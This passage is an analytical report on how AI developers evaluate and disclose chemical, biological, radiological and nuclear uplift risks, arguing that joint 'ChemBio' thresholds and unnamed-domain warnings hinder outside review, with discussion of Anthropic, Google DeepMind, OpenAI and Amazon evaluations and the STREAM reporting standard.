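None of this shows that chemistry is the greater risk, because the chemists and biologists rated different scenarios and nobody rated both domains. A 3 from one group may not mean more help than a 2 from the other. The rubric measures help against what an expert already has, so a biologist used to good software and a well-organised literature might rate the same help lower than a chemist would, or the reverse.

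Uplift is also only one part of risk, and a chemical weapon does not spread from person to person. The ratings do not suggest that the danger from chemistry is growing. The two chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 highly considered it equivalent to Mythos 5, and the biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal or lower.

Anthropic's finding on chemical weapons appears less certain than its finding on biological ones. Readers can't tell this from a joint judgment, and they may well assume that the company is equally sure about both.

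### The argument for putting biology first

Anthropic explains its wider reasoning in periodic risk reports, which cover all its models and safeguards together. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the period up to 15 July. It treats chemical and biological weapons together and, like the February report, has a separate threat model for novel weapons. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the chemical and biological part in *Anthropic Risk Report*, under the title "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production".

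Biological risk gets the emphasis because of the scale of its worst case. Anthropic calculates that even a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thinks a novel pathogen could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. Mowshowitz agrees that weapons with pandemic potential should come first, and describes a chemical attack, or a biological one that does not sustain itself, as terrible but a much smaller threat.

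Anthropic then estimates how likely such a catastrophe is, by splitting it into steps. As Mowshowitz reports the figures, the chance that any one well-resourced actor makes an attempt is 1% to 10%. The chance that an attempt succeeds is also 1% to 10%. If it succeeds, the chance that someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon is 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the three gives the risk from one actor:

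lowest: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000 per decade

highest: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per decade

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's overall figures range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If both figures are per decade, they are exactly ten times those for one actor, so the calculation seems to assume about ten such actors.

Mowshowitz doubts several of these inputs, arguing that large states would be more likely to try than the estimate assumes if they believed they could succeed, and that the figure for use or release looks "crazy low", especially for accidents. Mowshowitz also argues that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives, which is what is being investigated, and that a 2% risk per decade, the top of the range, would be enough to make this a very important danger to contain. Mowshowitz still finds Anthropic's overall rating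 of "low, but not negligible" reasonable for now.

These numbers exclude chemical risk, because the calculation defines success as creating something much worse than COVID-19, and a chemical weapon could hardly qualify. Leaving chemistry out is defensible if the aim is to estimate the total risk of catastrophe, since chemical attacks may add little to it. But readers therefore can't take the "low" rating as evidence that Anthropic's models would give little help to someone making a chemical weapon.

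The August report also explains a change to the CB-2 threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers with novel weapons. It now requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but says they do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. The Next Web's account of Anthropic's acknowledgement does not name a domain, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic means biology, chemistry or both.

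The same problem affects the report's disclosure of a safeguards failure at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the users had written for harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 conversations the model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

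This was a sensible way to investigate a failure of biological filters, but it was not a search for chemical misuse, and finding little biological misuse is weak evidence about chemistry. Yet Anthropic revised its February rating from "very low" to "low" in the part of the report that assesses chemical and biological weapons together.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the model's system card under the heading "Biological Threats". They come largely from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model's help. The two scenarios concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths (a group of metals).

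Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth one, said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and running analyses but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

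The passages that Mowshowitz quotes give results by scenario, with no separate rating for chemical weapons. The rare-earth scenario can't serve as one because its subject is not a weapon. It could belong to chemistry, or to biology if it involved microbes that extract metals. In its announcement of the model, Anthropic says the safeguards on the public version cover cybersecurity and biology, and does not mention chemistry there.

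Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision but wants Anthropic to explain "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Because the threshold is joint, Anthropic would have to answer separately for biology and chemistry. A feasibility score of 8 out of 10 on a bacteriophage problem might be enough to cause concern about biology, but it would not show how close the model was to the threshold in chemistry.

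## What does a near-threshold warning tell a reader if it names no domain?

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level for CBRN weapons in August 2025, and Google did not name the domain. A reader can infer from such a warning that the model could soon reach the threshold, or may already have done so, in at least one domain. The reader can't tell which specialists should look at the model next or how close it is to the threshold. Nor can the reader safely assume that the domain is biology, because when Amazon later tested one of its models in all four domains, only the radiological result crossed the threshold.

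### Why developers set an alert early

Developers test models at intervals, and models can improve a good deal between tests. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold slightly below each one. This safety buffer is meant to keep a model from reaching the critical level unnoticed between tests. If models start to improve faster, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

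The size of the buffer should depend on how fast models are improving. On the invented scale used earlier, where 1 is the threshold, a developer could set the alert at:

alert = 1 − (monthly improvement × months between tests) − allowance for testing error

Suppose the threshold is 1, and the developer tests every six months and allows 0.05 for error. If models improve by 0.04 a month in biology and 0.01 a month in chemistry, the alert level should be 0.71 for biology and 0.89 for chemistry. A single alert level for both would have to be the lower figure, 0.71. At these rates, a model that reached 0.71 in biology would reach the threshold in about seven months, while one that reached it in chemistry would take more than two years. A reader told only that the model had reached "the CBRN alert" could not tell which domain had triggered it, or how soon the model might reach the threshold.

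Google's real alerts may draw on expert opinion as well as test results, so they do not follow a formula. When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to reset the alert. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate, and some alerts will be false alarms.

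An alert does not commit Google to telling anyone outside the company. Google aims to inform governments under a much stricter condition, when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

The public account of the alert is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests because Deep Think was so different from earlier Gemini 2.5 models. The alert concerned the "CBRN Uplift Level 1" threshold. At the time, a model reached this threshold if it could substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

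Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert. In a summary table, it added that the model gave uplift in "some stages of some harm journeys", meaning some of the steps between an attacker's first idea and an attack. Google DeepMind needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the threshold itself. It did not name the domain, and it withheld details of its threat models to prevent misuse.

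A reader's best guess at the unnamed domain is biology, because it is the only one in both sets of Google DeepMind's in-house test results. The published multiple-choice results cover biology and chemistry. The in-house open-ended questions, which experts marked by hand, cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not chemical ones, though outside testers did examine chemistry.

The domain is still only a guess, because the alert rested mainly on other evidence. Eight internal and seven external experts tried to get help from the model in a few scenarios that Google DeepMind chose because earlier tests had shown warning signs there. The experts estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches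 in parts of the process. Google DeepMind did not say which weapons the scenarios involved or what the experts specialised in, so a reader cannot rule out any of the four domains.

Deep Think was also at the alert level for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind published its scores in that domain. On one set of hacking challenges, the model solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Readers can see that the model struggled most with hard tasks and can track that score in later models, but they have no similar information for the CBRN alert.

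The laboratory responded with safeguards for CBRN as a whole. It blocked dangerous answers, had software flag suspicious use for human reviewers, and prepared to disable the accounts of serious offenders. An internal council reviewed the written safety case before launch. Broad safeguards are a sensible response, and if they work equally well in every domain, users do not need to know which domain caused the warning. But an outsider who wants to check that the safeguards work where the model is most dangerous must either know which domain that is or test all four.

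### Gemini 3 Pro

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the lower alert threshold.

Google had revised its framework in the meantime, and the threshold now concerns "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google says its new methods assess real-world harm more directly and focus less on a model's capability in isolation. The revised threshold probably explains more of the difference than any change in the models. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than its predecessors on a benchmark of laboratory biology and about the same on one for troubleshooting virology experiments, so there is no sign that it knew less biology than Deep Think.

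The new rule may well be better, since knowledge alone does not cause harm. But because Google DeepMind never named the domain behind the first alert, outsiders cannot check whether the later results address the original concern. If that concern was about radiological weapons, for instance, the biology benchmarks are irrelevant to it.

Google DeepMind disclosed much more about each domain in this second report. Its red teamers found minimal uplift in all four. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mostly saved time by summarising public information. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was already on the web. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that the model could save trained users time, but that less trained users got little help and were sometimes worse off. Outside testers rated the potential for radiological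 and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels.

Readers got findings by domain for the model that stayed below the alert, but none for the model that reached it. This has a good security argument behind it, because an attacker learns little from hearing that a model is not much help. But it means that people trying to prepare lack the detail when it would be most useful.

### Tracked Capability Levels and Gemini 4

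In April 2026 Google added a second kind of lower level to its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a Google post updated that month, explain that Tracked Capability Levels are meant to catch "less extreme risks sooner". These levels are easy to confuse with alerts, but they measure something else:

| Level | What it means for CBRN | What Google does |
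|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Level | The model creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe" harm | Applies safeguards and assesses the remaining risk |
| Alert threshold | The model may soon reach the critical level | Investigates and prepares a response plan |
| Critical Capability Level | The model adds to expected harm "at severe scale" | Applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and writes a safety case |

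A model that helped only with smaller attacks could reach the tracked level and still be far from the critical one. Google defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, but it also uses early-warning tests to judge how close a model is to a tracked level.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance group GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels and proposes that other leading companies consider something similar, but objects that Google does not explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm. A chemical attack or a dirty bomb would more plausibly cause significant harm than severe harm, while an engineered pandemic would clearly be severe. If Google draws the line roughly there, the tracked level partly reflects chemical and radiological risk. A reader could then infer something about the domain from the level a model had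 reached, though the inference is weak without a definition.

Google used both levels for its next generation of models. The CBRN chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the two levels separately, with about five pages on the critical level and one on the tracked level. In the safeguards chapter, the part on whether the safeguards cover the right requests is about CBRN, but the part on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, is about "Chemical & Biological Harm". Google DeepMind evidently gives those two domains priority when it tests its defences. This shows where it expects attackers to try hardest, but Argon may have come closest to a threshold in a different domain.

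Google announced an even stronger model on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) highlights the model's cybersecurity skills and its ability to do long tasks. Under the framework, Google must assess a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. A new version of an existing model needs a full assessment only if it is so much more capable that the earlier case for its safety might no longer hold.

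### Claude Mythos 5

A result can be close to a threshold without a formal alert. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but described that judgment as "much less clear." Because CB-2 covers chemistry and biology together, readers can't tell from that phrase alone which of the two had become harder to rule out.

The extra safeguards Anthropic introduced with the model and its newest test for CB-2 both concern biology, which is indirect evidence that the warning does too. But a company might restrict biology first simply because a pandemic would be worse than harm from the other domains.

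Biology is the more likely source of the doubt, but chemistry may have added to it. The two chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 highly considered it equivalent to Mythos 5, so the earlier model was probably also quite helpful to them.

### A study that tested all four domains

The clearest example of what a domain result can add comes from Amazon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study with 527 participants and one unnamed model that had not yet been released. The team included CBRN specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights.

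The participants had a little relevant knowledge. In the chemical, biological and radiological groups, they needed at least one college-level course in a related subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear group had no minimum course requirement. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attack in one domain. In the first three domains, the planned attack was meant to cause 100 or more casualties, while the nuclear scenario was about acquiring and smuggling material.

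Each domain had three groups. The first wrote a plan using only the internet, then returned on a second day to improve it with the model. The second used only the internet and did not return. The third had the model from the start. This let the team measure the model's uplift both in writing a plan from scratch and in improving an existing one.

Scientists then graded the technical content of the plans, and specialists in terrorism and security graded the practical side. Neither group knew who had used the model. The team would call the uplift "material" only if at least one measure differed by at least 10% of its scale in both comparisons, and both differences were statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once.

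The team also checked whether the model's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's and whether the finished plans were likely to work. The table shows the limit for each domain in brackets.

| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level (10%) | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
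| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological finding held up in every test. Biology caused the least concern, although nine of the ten earlier uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues list dealt only or mainly with biology. A developer who had tested only biology would have missed the radiological finding.

The model did not improve the science in the chemical plans, but when people used it to revise a plan, the gain on the practical side came near the threshold for material uplift. This finding is much more useful than a near-threshold warning about "certain CBRN scenarios and stages", because the reader learns the domain and the kind of help.

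The expert-level scores also show why technical knowledge is a poor basis for a warning. Scores easily passed that level in all four domains and were highest in chemistry, yet chemistry showed no material uplift. A developer who relied on this measure would have issued a warning in every domain.

The limits for the chance of success call for more caution because the team based them on how often past plots had reached the same stage. About 55% of known chemical plots led to the use of an agent, against 7% of radiological ones, so the limit was much lower for the radiological plans. The chemical plans' 11% chance of delivery would have exceeded the radiological limit, and the radiological plans' 23% would have fallen below the chemical one. The finding of material uplift does not depend on these limits, so it is stronger evidence that the radiological domain was different.

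The study has other limitations. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the chances of success are expert guesses. The study used one scenario per domain, and readers can infer little about pandemics from an attack meant to infect 100 people. It also tested only one model, and another might have a different weakness.

Even so, Amazon could act on the result because it knew the domain. It trained the model not to give the specific kinds of radiological help the study had found, and it updated its content filters. When it ran the test again, the revised model no longer exceeded the limits.

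In a table comparing their study with earlier ones, Gupta and colleagues summarize their finding as "Below threshold overall", with radiological "slightly above". If one domain above the threshold were enough to put the overall result above it, the overall result would have been "above". The summary is still informative because the radiological result appears right after the overall one. If a system card had included only "Below threshold overall", readers would have had no reason to ask about radiological weapons.

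### What a named domain and a margin would allow

Many defences against CBRN weapons are specific to one domain. If a model were close to a biological threshold, health agencies could improve disease surveillance, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more strictly. A radiological warning would matter to hospitals and factories that keep strong radioactive sources, and to the agencies that run radiation detectors. After a chemical warning, suppliers could watch for suspicious purchases, and hospitals could check their stocks of antidotes. Few governments would pay for all these measures at once in response to a warning that didn't name the domain.

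The distance to the threshold affects how quickly a reader needs to act. Better disease surveillance can take years to build, so it is a reasonable response to a warning that a model may cross the threshold in two years. If the threshold is months away, it makes more sense to press the developer for stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

An outside laboratory that wanted to repeat the test would need both pieces of information. The domain determines which experts and volunteers to recruit, and the margin determines how many volunteers. Suppose the laboratory compares a group using the model with a group using only the internet, and wants to confirm that the uplift is below the threshold. A standard formula gives the number of people it needs in each group:

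n ≈ 12.4 × (s / m)²

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between people, and m is the margin. The constant 12.4 gives an 80% chance of confirming that a model is below the threshold when it really is, and a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at it. If s is 20 points, the laboratory needs about 50 people per group when the model is 10 points below the threshold, and about 200 when it is 5 points below.

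One domain would therefore take 100 people in the first case and 400 in the second. If the developer had not named the domain, the laboratory would have to test all four, with 400 or 1,600 people in total and a panel of experts for each domain. If the laboratory did not know the margin either, it could not tell which size of study to plan, and might work for months on one too small to settle the question.

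A warning that names no domain still has some uses. Outsiders can ask the developer what it has done about it and test whether the safeguards resist common jailbreaks. Emergency services can check the protective equipment that most CBRN attacks would require. These measures mostly limit the damage after an attack has begun. Preventing an attack depends much more on knowing which materials to guard and which purchases to watch.

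## Can outside reviewers check an aggregated finding?

Outside reviewers can often check a finding that a model is above a joint threshold, because good evidence from one domain is enough. A finding that a model is below the threshold is much harder to check, because it needs support in every domain and most of the evidence developers publish concerns biology.

### From the rating back to the evidence

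To check a published rating, a reviewer first finds the relevant threshold in the version of the developer's safety framework that applied at the time. The reviewer then needs to know which tests bear on that threshold, how the model scored on them, and what rule the developer used to turn the scores into a conclusion. If any of these is missing, the reviewer can still form an opinion of the model but can't check the developer's reasoning.

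A joint label can stop this search early. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model trained on extra biology data, met its threshold for High capability in "the Biological and Chemical domain" but not its threshold for Critical. It then describes the model's "incremental biological capability findings" compared with GPT-5.5. Those findings are enough to support "High", but to accept "below Critical" a reviewer also needs some reason to think that the model is below Critical in chemistry.

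One could reasonably argue that extra biology training left the model's chemistry ability roughly where it was in GPT-5.5. The reviewer would then turn to the GPT-5.5 system card, which lists seven tests under "Biological and Chemical", followed by two outside evaluations of "Bio Capabilities" and a "Bio Bug Bounty". None of those ten titles mentions chemical weapons, and the closest is a test of biochemistry knowledge. Some of the troubleshooting questions may involve chemistry, but after searching two documents the reviewer may still have no chemical result to examine.

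Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that a model is below the threshold in biology and 70% confident that it is below the threshold in chemistry. Their confidence that it is below both thresholds can't be higher than 70%, and it could be as low as 65% (95 + 70 − 100). If more biological testing raised the first figure to 99%, joint confidence would still be only 69% to 70%. Raising the chemical figure to 90% instead would bring joint confidence to between 85% and 90%.

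### What STREAM asks developers to publish

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard to make this kind of checking easier. The first version, released in August 2025, covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. The team included people from the research organisations METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and it consulted 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

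| Group | Criteria | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat a test concerns, which scores would matter, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the source of the answer key, and how grading worked |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and how testers drew out its full ability |
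| Model performance | 3 | Typical or highest scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

A reviewer awards 1 point for each criterion that a report satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human-graded and model-graded tests, so usually no more than 23 apply to one test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies the criteria.

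The first and last groups matter most for an aggregated rating. Under threat relevance, a developer must link each test to a threat model that describes the type of attacker, the "misuse vector" (for example, a known or a novel pathogen) and the AI capabilities of concern. The developer must also state whether any score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

In STREAM's sample text, a fictional developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them. Easy tests are often like this, because failing one is stronger evidence than passing it. To support a joint finding of "below", a developer would need a test of this kind in each domain.

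The developer must also say what evidence would have changed its conclusion (STREAM calls this a falsification condition) and whether it registered that condition in advance. In the sample text, the fictional developer would have raised its risk level if at least three of five conditions had been met. One was the model scoring above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks, and another was more than half of an expert panel calling for stronger safeguards.

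Pooled conditions like these can raise false alarms or miss dangers. A model that beat the experts on one chemical and one biological benchmark would meet the first condition, despite doing so only once in each domain. The panel condition could miss a danger. If a panel had seven biologists and three chemists, all three chemists might want stronger safeguards and still make up only 30% of the vote. If each domain had its own condition, a reviewer could see that the chemists were unanimous.

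STREAM also requires developers to disclose notable disagreements and explain how they dealt with them. In its example, three of eight safety staff dissent, an outside panel sides with the majority by two to one, and the company's leaders hear both views. This disclosure is more useful than the final rating alone because a reviewer can judge the dissenters' reasons. However, a developer might still report a dissent specifically about chemistry only as general staff disagreement about "ChemBio" risk.

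### One conclusion for two domains

STREAM does not require developers to give separate chemical and biological conclusions. A developer that properly describes the threat behind each test will usually reveal the test's domain. But the criterion on conclusions requires only the developer's "ChemBio capability and risk conclusions", and the reporting template has one space for the capability level and one for the risk level.

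McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample conclusion as exemplary reporting, but none of its sources of evidence is identified as chemical alone. In the sample, a fictional developer places its model in a "Medium Risk" category for ChemBio and lists six sources. Four are explicitly about biology or biosecurity, one is a red-teaming exercise with no stated domain, and one is a set of 12 unpublished ChemBio scenarios.

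The scoring doesn't close this gap. Reviewers grade only the tests that appear in a report, so a developer loses no points for a test it never ran. A company could describe its biological benchmarks perfectly, run none in chemistry, and still get full marks for a joint conclusion. Careful threat descriptions would at least help readers notice the gap. Developers could fix the problem with little extra work by completing the template's section on conclusions once for each domain.

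McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge other limits of STREAM. They count only information in the model report itself, so a human baseline published elsewhere earns no credit unless the developer repeats it there. They assess the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it fully. They also warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe.

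STREAM's restriction to benchmarks leaves out much of the evidence. In Epoch AI's review of system cards, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On those figures, STREAM would fully cover less than half of Anthropic's tests. McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice on reporting human uplift studies. Anthropic's CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on expert opinion, so a reviewer would have learned little about the most important evidence from even a perfect STREAM score.

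### How three model reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

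Two of the researchers usually graded each test independently, and all three then met to settle their differences, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The three also sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment. The table gives the results the researchers singled out.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
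| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues took the best reporting on each criterion from any of the three companies and found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. Developers could therefore improve their reporting a lot by copying one another. For example, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts.

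Such omissions can change how a reader sees a model. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts' virology score came from a harder version of the test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress, perhaps because the easier version no longer measured the difference between the two models.

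No company met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question from its benchmarks, a full account of how it drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that security or commercial worries may explain the first two omissions. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but did not explain how the results would combine to change its overall judgment. Reviewers of an aggregated rating need that explanation most, because it would show how much a strong result in one domain counts.

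The study offers very little on chemistry. Reed and colleagues treat ChemBio as a single risk domain and do not compare how well the companies reported chemical and biological tests. Of the twelve tests or groups of tests in their key, only the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is described as covering chemistry, and it also covers biology. The Gemini report's account of that test at least partly met 5 of 19 criteria. The study therefore shows how well three companies reported tests that were almost entirely biological.

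### Have later system cards improved?

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they looked only at spring 2025 and recommended repeating the exercise. Later cards support that impression, especially in how companies label their tests. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic put six biological tests under the heading "CBRN evaluations". Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections for chemical risk evaluations, biological risk evaluations, and "Biological risk results". The newer card also sorts automated tests by whether they are relevant to CB-1 or CB-2, as STREAM's threat-relevance criteria would encourage.

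A reviewer of that card can immediately see which domain the main results cover. But the chemical section is only about a page long, while the biological sections run to about nine pages and include two uplift trials. The clearer headings add no chemical evidence, but they make the shortage easier to notice.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes red-team findings for all four CBRN domains, while OpenAI still used the joint heading "Biological and Chemical" for GPT-5.5. Companies have been slower to separate their conclusions by domain than their tests. For example, Anthropic ends the main analysis of novel chemical and biological weapons in one risk report with a single "Overall assessment of risk".

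### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

The September 2026 outside review of Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1 is a good test of what reviewers can do with a system card alone. The reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same card, takes Anthropic's judgment to mean that the model can't replicate "rare chemical or biological talent". This is a fair reading, and it makes clear that the judgment is a claim about both chemical and biological experts.

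The reviewers could count the experts, see how recently Anthropic had added new tests, and compare the conditions for people and models. They found a possible flaw in the RNA design test, where human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on using its tools, access to a graphics processor and up to one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

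The reviewers estimated that the people had received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. They priced the tokens at $50 and the time of a specialist in machine learning for biology at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two to three hours of work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. Including the cost of the processor would narrow the gap. The reviewers' main point, which matters more than the exact ratio, is that models often do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power. They asked Anthropic to raise the limit, show how scores changed with more computing power, or justify the existing limit.

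If the reviewers are right, the published score understates what Mythos 5.1 can do in biology. It has no direct bearing on chemical weapons. The reviewers treated the small number of chemistry experts as part of a general shortage, and their conclusion, like Anthropic's, covered both domains together.

Separate findings would probably not have reversed that conclusion, since none of the chemists gave the model the top rating. But the reviewers could well have reached different conclusions for biology and chemistry. They might have agreed with Anthropic about biology but said that three ratings, one of them a zero, were too few to settle the question for chemistry. Anthropic would then have known that it should hire more chemists next.

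The reviewers could not examine the unpublished evidence or test the model. For some other risks, such as a model acting autonomously, Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version. The reviewers found no sign that it had done so for chemical and biological risks, and called this "highly concerning". At a minimum, they wanted an independent assessor to see all the non-public data behind the judgment and ask follow-up questions. They also recommended hiring more experts and developing new automated tests for CB-2, partly because slow, subjective exercises may become impractical as models improve.

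### Reviews with more access

Reviewers with access to unpublished material can reach a less favourable verdict. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had rated that risk very low. METR had access to non-public material from the company and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this rating.

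METR published a review and later an updated version, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as discussed. So reviewers with access can improve the public record as well as criticise it. This doesn't mean Anthropic's chemical and biological findings would fail a similar review, because the evidence is different.

Anthropic's governance rules also allow for an outside audit. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can demand an audit of the risk reports but had not done so. Even if the published report combined the chemical and biological evidence, an auditor could ask for each separately.

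Outside testing of the models themselves has so far added mostly biological evidence. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests, and its results on longer agent tasks were strong but less conclusive. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version close to the released model set new records on three of four knowledge benchmarks.

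These findings are domain-specific, so a reader can see what they cover. SecureBio also discloses which versions it tested, for how long, and whether limited access could have affected its judgment. It keeps control of its analysis and publishes its own reports so that a company can't present its results out of context. SecureBio's conclusions concern biology, so separate chemical data would not have changed them. But a reader who sees its results under a company's "Biological and Chemical" heading could easily assume that outsiders had checked both domains.

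Reviewers can also challenge the reasoning behind a rating without testing a model. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers rely on inadequate benchmarks and put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the skill that people normally learn by doing. Brent and McKelvey worry that this creates a false sense of security about biological weapons. One of their main examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

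The example is evidence that a determined person can acquire some practical skills without the usual training. It is weaker evidence about biology, where keeping organisms alive and working with them may require different skills. Readers can weigh that objection because Brent and McKelvey make clear that they are using a chemical case to support a biological argument. When a developer writes only that attackers lack the practical skills for "chemical and biological weapons", a reviewer can't tell which skills it means, or whether it is using evidence from one domain to support a claim about the other.

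## Can ratings be compared across developers or over time?

Two developers' ratings are comparable only if they cover the same domains, kinds of attacker and scale of harm, and usually they do not. One developer's ratings can be just as hard to compare over time, because companies rewrite their thresholds between models. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Results for a single domain are easier to compare across such changes if the developer keeps running the same tests.

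### Which domains the ratings cover

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* described an emerging consensus that safety frameworks should include CBRN threats. By late 2026, only one of the four developers in this table still rated all four domains.

| Developer | Domains rated | Levels | Results by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
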